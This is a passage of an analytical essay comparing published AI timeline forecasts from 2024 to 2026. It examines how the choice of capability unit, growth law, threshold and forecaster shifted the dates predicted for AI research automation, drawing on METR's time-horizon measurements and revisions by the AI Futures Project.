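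The choice of unit adds an error that testing more tasks of the same kind would not remove. The gap Naam found between benchmark-based and real-work horizons is more than five doublings, which is larger than METR's whole interval for Opus 4.5. Other units have the same weakness. For example, METR's main interval for the acceleration in Anthropic's index was narrower than the range METR got from other reasonable analyses.

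A forecaster whose range starts to look too low can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles for the longest time horizon at the end of the year were 15 and 40 hours. In March, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. The horizon reported in November was about 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach roughly 52 hours by the end of December. The January range was somewhat too low, but the March revision, which raised the central guess by about two doublings, now looks too high. The comparison is rough because METR switched to new tasks.

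### Mixing models

A forecaster who can't choose between growth models can give each a weight and combine their probabilities:

chance of reaching the threshold by date t = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + …

The weights add up to 1, and P₁(t) is the chance that the threshold is reached by date t if model 1 is right. The forecaster should average the models' probabilities instead of their median dates, since averaging the dates would discard the disagreement between models.

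Two models both start from a horizon of 12 hours in March 2026. In the fast one, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and the median time to reach 2,000 hours is 27 months, with an 80% range of 22 to 32. In the slow one, it doubles about every 7 months, and the median is 52 months, with an 80% range of 43 to 63. An equally weighted mixture of the two has a median of 37 months and an 80% range of 23 to 59.

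These figures are almost the same as those from the single distribution with an uncertain doubling time and threshold, but the probability is spread very differently. The single distribution puts about 19% of its probability on the six months around the median. The mixture puts only about 4% there, because those months are unlikely under both models, so its median is a poor date to plan around.

The median also depends heavily on the weights. It falls to 31 months if the fast model gets 60% of the weight instead of 50%, and rises to 45 months if that model gets 40%. A reader who sees only the median can't tell whether a 14-month change came from new measurements or from a small change in the forecaster's confidence in one model.

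Past fit is only a limited guide to how much weight each model should get. The four growth models in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* differ by at most about 6 points on a score that adds up the logarithms of predicted probabilities. Converting the scores directly into weights would turn a 6-point gap into a ratio of about 400 to 1 (e⁶), which would be far too confident. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that attempts are independent "certainly wrong", and treating related attempts as separate evidence exaggerates small differences in fit. A curve that predicts held-out results slightly better may also be no better at predicting the next three years.

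New measurements are a fairer test of the two models, though a single one may not distinguish them. For 20 November 2026, the fast model predicts a horizon of 62 hours and the slow model predicts 28. The reported 40 hours is about equally far from both on a logarithmic scale, so the weights should stay at 50% each. But if the starting horizon for Opus 4.6 was really 7 hours 11 minutes, the figure from METR's unpublished tasks, the predictions fall to 37 and 17 hours, and the same result favours the fast model. By March 2028 the two predictions will differ ninefold, so even an imprecise measurement could probably distinguish them.

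Adding a model in which progress stalls affects the upper end of the range most. Suppose the forecaster gives 10% to a curve that levels off below 2,000 hours and divides the rest equally between the other two. The median wait rises from 37 to 43 months, but the 80% range no longer has a latest date, because AI has at most a 90% chance of ever reaching the threshold under this mixture.

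## Published forecasts from 2024 to 2026 compared

Published forecasts usually differ in several ways besides the capability unit, so their dates alone don't show how much the choice of unit affected them. Two of the forecasts in the table below have no fixed unit. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), combined METR's time horizons with his own trials of AI agents on software engineering ("SWE") and a good deal of judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the opinions of a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

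| Forecast | Milestone | Unit | Growth law | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI does an AI researcher's work | effective compute | steady | about 5 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 | 2027 |
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | month-long software tasks | 50% horizon | exponential | 167 hours | mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | superhuman coder | 80% horizon | exponential or superexponential | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 2027 |
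| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | 80% horizon | mostly superexponential | 3 years | late 2029 |
| Kwa for METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI R&D automated | share of research tasks | S-shaped | 99% | 2032 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | AI R&D parity | none fixed | judgement | none | early 2031 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | 80% horizon | mostly superexponential | 1 year | mid-2028 |
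| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | none | none | none | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | coding uplift, time horizon and revenue | close to exponential for uplift | about 32x for uplift | November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | several | depends on the method | depends on the method | 2027 |

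AI R&D parity is the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI R&D than to go back to using 2020 AI. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone is early 2030, a year before Greenblatt's. Parity is easier to reach than Greenblatt's "full automation", the point at which firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%. He gives parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26%, up from 15%. Comparing the old 15% with the new 30% would overstate the change in his forecast, because about four points of the increase come from the difference between the milestones.

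Kwa's 2032 forecast is not fully independent of the AI Futures Project's work, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the Project's. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was much vaguer, suggesting that AI might match researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends held.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are about 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's. The Institute's broader milestone explains little of this gap, because Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about as broad, and in August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for it was less than two and a half years away. The Institute's panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and its medians assume that the milestone arrives this century. Because the panel had no capability unit or threshold, a critic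 can't correct a particular input and see how the date changes.

### One team's changing inputs

The AI Futures Project's record comes closer to an experiment, because the same people repeatedly dated the same milestone and published their reasons for each change. These are two members' medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
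| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

(Late 2029 is the April update's figure for Kokotajlo's earlier median, which the December write-up gave as 2030.)

Over eight months, both men moved their dates about two years earlier, but the gap between those dates stayed at about two years. The choice of unit can't explain the gap, since both men relied on time horizons in December and April. When a reader pointed out in August that their dates weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

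### December 2025: later dates in the same unit

The December model still used the time horizon to set the threshold, but it forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. According to the AI Futures Project, much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

Assumptions about how much AI speeds up research can move a forecast date by years. Suppose the threshold is 60 months away at today's pace. If AI's help doubles the average pace until the threshold is reached, the wait is 30 months, but if it raises the pace by only 20%, the wait is 50 months.

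The milestone also changed from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder. Lifland describes the superhuman coder as similar but somewhat harder to reach, so this change should have made the forecast date earlier. The other changes must therefore have delayed it by slightly more than the published three to five years.

The forecasters' own views shifted less than their model did. Lifland had distrusted the earlier model and expected the superhuman coder in 2030, while the model's date was December 2028. His December 2025 median for the Automated Coder was about two years later than his earlier 2030 forecast.

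When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028, a year later than in the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median moved from 2027 while the team was writing, and that they kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. Other members' medians ran from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Comparing the scenario's year with Kokotajlo's later medians therefore adds a year of apparent delay that has nothing to do with AI progress.

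### April 2026: a faster trend and a lower threshold

In April, Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier after he shortened the doubling time and lowered the threshold. The AI Futures Project didn't say how much each change contributed, but the waiting-time formulas give an estimate.

The table starts in early March 2026 from an 80% time horizon of 2.4 hours, one-fifth of the 12-hour 50% time horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6.

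| Doubling time and threshold | Wait if the doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, 3 years (old inputs) | 62 months | 38 months |
| 4 months, 3 years | 45 months | 28 months |
| 5.5 months, 1 year | 53 months | 35 months |
| 4 months, 1 year (new inputs) | 39 months | 26 months |

The 10% rule gives dates of about May 2029 and May 2028, close to Kokotajlo's published medians. The effects of the two changes overlap because each doubling that the lower threshold removes saves less time when doublings are shorter. Averaged over the two possible orders of making the changes, the shorter doubling time accounts for 68% of the total shift under exponential growth and 79% under the 10% rule. Applying these shares to the published shift of about 18 months attributes 12 to 14 months to the doubling time and 4 to 6 months to the threshold.

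Lifland's revision suggests that the change in threshold may explain even less of the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast. Lifland's median also moved by about 18 months, although the update mentions no change to his threshold. He shortened the doubling time by 18%, from 5.5 months to 4.5, which would cut a wait of roughly 70 months by about 13. The remaining five months probably came from adding newer models to the data, and Kokotajlo's forecast used the same data.

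Part of the faster trend came from a change in METR's measurements. METR had just revised its tasks, and the revision alone cut the doubling time for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89. This 18% reduction is the same size as Lifland's, which may be a coincidence. Newer models did continue the fast trend, but a forecaster could have shortened the doubling time this much without any new model.

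Opus 4.6 influenced both of Kokotajlo's inputs. Its measured horizon supported the shorter doubling time, and he lowered the threshold because the model impressed him in general. Lowering the threshold is reasonable if a model with a 12-hour horizon is more useful than expected for that horizon. But if he was impressed mainly because the horizon was long, he counted the same evidence twice.

Ryan Greenblatt's update shows that a forecast date can depend only loosely on a time horizon. In August 2025, he noted that the year's progress had included no very large jumps. By March 2026, he thought AI's 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. That is a difference of 4.3 doublings, or more than 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling. But he expected such tasks to make up only a modest part of AI R&D, so his probability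 of full automation by the end of 2028 rose by 11 percentage points and stayed well below 50%.

### August 2026: three anchors and one answer

In August, the AI Futures Project began using coding uplift and revenue, as well as the time horizon, to set the threshold. The group had told a reader in April that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better than METR's trend, so it didn't choose uplift after seeing the resulting date. By August, however, it had only a few staff surveys rather than a solid trend.

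Kokotajlo guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, and the team then calculated the results. He was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", which made him slightly more confident.

The agreement would be surprising if the three dates were independent. The simple uplift forecast alone ranges over 31 months, from September 2027 to April 2030, depending on which defensible inputs it uses. Three dates drawn at random from that span would fall within six months of one another only about 10% of the time. All three methods could be right, but there are several other possible explanations for the agreement.

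Kokotajlo chose every parameter, and someone who already expects automation around the end of 2027 may find a 20x uplift threshold more natural than 100x, even without calculating a date. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his.

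The methods also share data. The revenue method assumes that revenue grows exponentially with the ECI, and the uplift method uses Anthropic's version of the ECI to correct its doubling time for Claude Mythos Preview. All three methods use the same forecast of effective compute to turn a requirement into a date.

Because the three methods share a forecast of effective compute growth, an error in that forecast shifts all their dates in the same direction. Suppose, as an invented example, that they require 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 more orders of magnitude. At the forecast rate of 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the waits are 16, 18 and 19 months. If effective compute actually grows by only one order of magnitude a year, the waits become 24, 26 and 29 months. These are still within five months of each other, but each is at least eight months longer than forecast.

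Revenue could have been the most independent of the three, since it comes from customers rather than from tests or staff surveys. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog trusted it least, because much of AI revenue in 2026 came from corporate pilot projects and deals in which suppliers financed their own customers. Another noted that competition could hold revenue down however capable the models became. These errors would push the date in opposite directions, so it is unclear in advance whether the revenue date is too early or too late.

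Kokotajlo also compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and more data later raised the estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. But the percentage depends on the averaging method. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graded predictions also include uplift, so this check isn't independent of the other three.

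Switching units hardly changed Kokotajlo's forecast, though the agreement among the three anchors is weak evidence that the date is right. The growth law mattered more. The simple uplift forecast would reach the full model's threshold of 32x in September 2028, about nine months after the full model's median of about December 2027. Most of that gap presumably comes from AI speeding up its own development and from uplift growing faster as the Automated Coder approaches.

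The dates depended most on the choice of forecaster. The median dates from Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland spanned 26 months, but their 90% dates were much further apart. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland and Halstead had adjusted the model's dates for risks that no unit captures, such as unnoticed mistakes in the model.

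### November 2026: several methods for one milestone

Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and, according to Lorica, interviewed roughly 15 employees. Lifland and colleagues read the results as a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress due to AI. They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | What it extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
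| Filtered AI Futures Model | simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | shares of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

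Research taste was an input to the group's model before it became a unit for extrapolation. The model measures taste in standard deviations of human researchers' skill and assumes that each additional standard deviation multiplies the value of the chosen experiments by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimate that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, each standard deviation multiplies the value by about 1.6 (the cube root of 4).

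This unit is appealing because its threshold follows from the milestone: a Superhuman AI Researcher must match the best people. Suppose AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and gained three standard deviations a year, a rate invented for this example. It would close the three-standard-deviation gap to a top researcher by September 2027. At two standard deviations a year, it would take until March 2028, and starting one standard deviation lower would add another six months at that rate.

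There is little evidence on the starting value or the rate. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste. Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in these tests on tasks with checkable answers. Because of these results, Lifland assumed somewhat faster progress in research taste, while Kokotajlo's assumption was already higher. However, AI may be worse at choosing experiments whose value is harder to check.

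The filtered model instead runs many simulations with different parameters and keeps those in which AI speeds up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Few simulations remain, because even Kokotajlo's August settings had given a speed-up that large a less than 4% chance. In those that remain, AI usually has better research taste than in the simple extrapolation, and its growing contribution to research accelerates progress further, so the filtered model gives the earliest date.

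Keeping only the runs that match a measurement treats it as exact, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Suppose METR would report such a large speed-up in 80% of cases where it was real and in 10% of cases where it wasn't. A forecaster who trusted the 4% would then put the chance that it was real at only 25%:

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

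These error rates are invented. Lifland and colleagues reasonably took the surprise as evidence that their model was wrong, but a model they think is wrong is a poor basis for the February 2027 date. They report that the date becomes later when they also require the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

The methods give dates that span about 16 months, and differences in the unit account for only part of that. The simpler methods, which don't add a further speed-up from automation, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, a range of about a year. Within one method, the starting assumption can matter nearly as much. Uplift per index point gives December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI had no meaningful effect until 12 months ago, because the whole speed-up must then have happened in a year.

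Comparing the November forecast with August's roughly separates the effect of changing the unit from the effect of the new data. In August, coding uplift had the most weight in the group's model, and Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about the end of 2028. Extrapolating labour uplift in November gives mid-2028, about six months earlier. Using research taste instead moves the date another nine to 12 months earlier. However, the August model included AI's effect on its own development, and the November extrapolation of labour uplift does not. Including that effect would make the labour uplift date earlier, so the new data would account for more of the change.

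### Replies to the November update

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the update was in the right direction but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because lowering the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from just over half to just under half only moves the median from late 2027 to early 2028. Mowshowitz also suspects that many people were belatedly accepting what AI companies had been saying for months. If so, part of the November revision reflects older evidence.

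*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises stronger objections. One is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for AI and everything else. Companies can't keep raising the share of compute they use for experiments for long, so a forecaster who attributes the effect of that increase to AI will extrapolate a trend that is too steep.

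Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, a figure Tadepalli had earlier used to explain METR's results. If it did, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. The calculation appears to assume that a company's research speed is proportional to the square root of its headcount, so a company with one-fiftieth of its staff would need each person to be about seven times as fast to maintain its pace (√50 ≈ 7).

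OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3x. This is a better question than "how many times faster are you?", because people have to weigh AI against something they value. But it measures the gain over an older model rather than over working without AI. If, hypothetically, GPT-5.2 already made these researchers 1.5 times as fast, the full speed-up would be about 2x. That is still far below 7x, though the two figures come from different companies.

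If Tadepalli is right about uplift, the labour and filtered forecasts both start from values that are too high, and the August median of about the end of 2028 is a better guide than any date in early 2027. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind caught up with its competitors even though its reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. This is weaker evidence, since the gap between the companies' internal models can't be inferred from their released ones.

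Tom Davidson accepted much shorter timelines but was less convinced that progress would keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he considers it very plausible that a shortage of computing for experiments will limit the speed-up later. That doubt affects another of the November methods, in which Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model of Davidson's that gives superintelligence in about a year, and infer that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027. The model assumes that better software alone can sustain the acceleration, and Davidson thinks the evidence on that is still inconclusive.

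Cotra's date depends on a similar condition. She writes in her response to METR's report that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. Superintelligence is a later milestone than the Superhuman AI Researcher. Tadepalli argues that METR's report gives little information about the step between them, because progress outside AI research may need data that is slow to collect.

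Cotra also thinks that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. METR's overall figure of 1.9 is close to that, but the AI-driven part alone, which Lifland and colleagues put at 1.7, is still some way below it. The same report can therefore support the view that the threshold has been crossed or that it has not, depending on which speed-up the threshold refers to.

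### What moved the dates

These are approximate sizes for the effects in the AI Futures Project's forecasts:

| Cause | Where it can be seen | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Growth law, including AI's help with research | *AI 2027* model to December 2025 model | a large part of 36 to 60 months later |
| Growth law | simple and full uplift forecasts, August 2026 | about 9 months earlier |
| New data and revised METR tasks | Kokotajlo's doubling time, April 2026 | 12 to 14 months earlier |
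| New data | uplift forecasts, August to November 2026 | about 6 months earlier |
| Threshold | Kokotajlo's 3 years to 1, April 2026 | at most 4 to 6 months earlier |
| Unit | Kokotajlo's three anchors, August 2026 | close to zero |
| Unit | labour uplift to research taste, November 2026 | 9 to 12 months earlier |
| Milestone | Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher, December 2025 | about 12 months later |
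| Forecaster | Kokotajlo to Lifland, August 2026 | 26 months later |

Changing the unit moved the date by a year at most, less than changing the growth law or the forecaster did. The unit had almost no effect in August, when Kokotajlo set the parameters for all three anchors and their dates came from a single forecast of effective compute. It had more effect in November, when the methods started from different measurements and didn't all use the same model.

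The effects can't be added together because each comparison holds different things fixed. Differences between medians can also exaggerate the time between milestones. Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but he expects the second to follow the first by only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and together those chances push the later median back.
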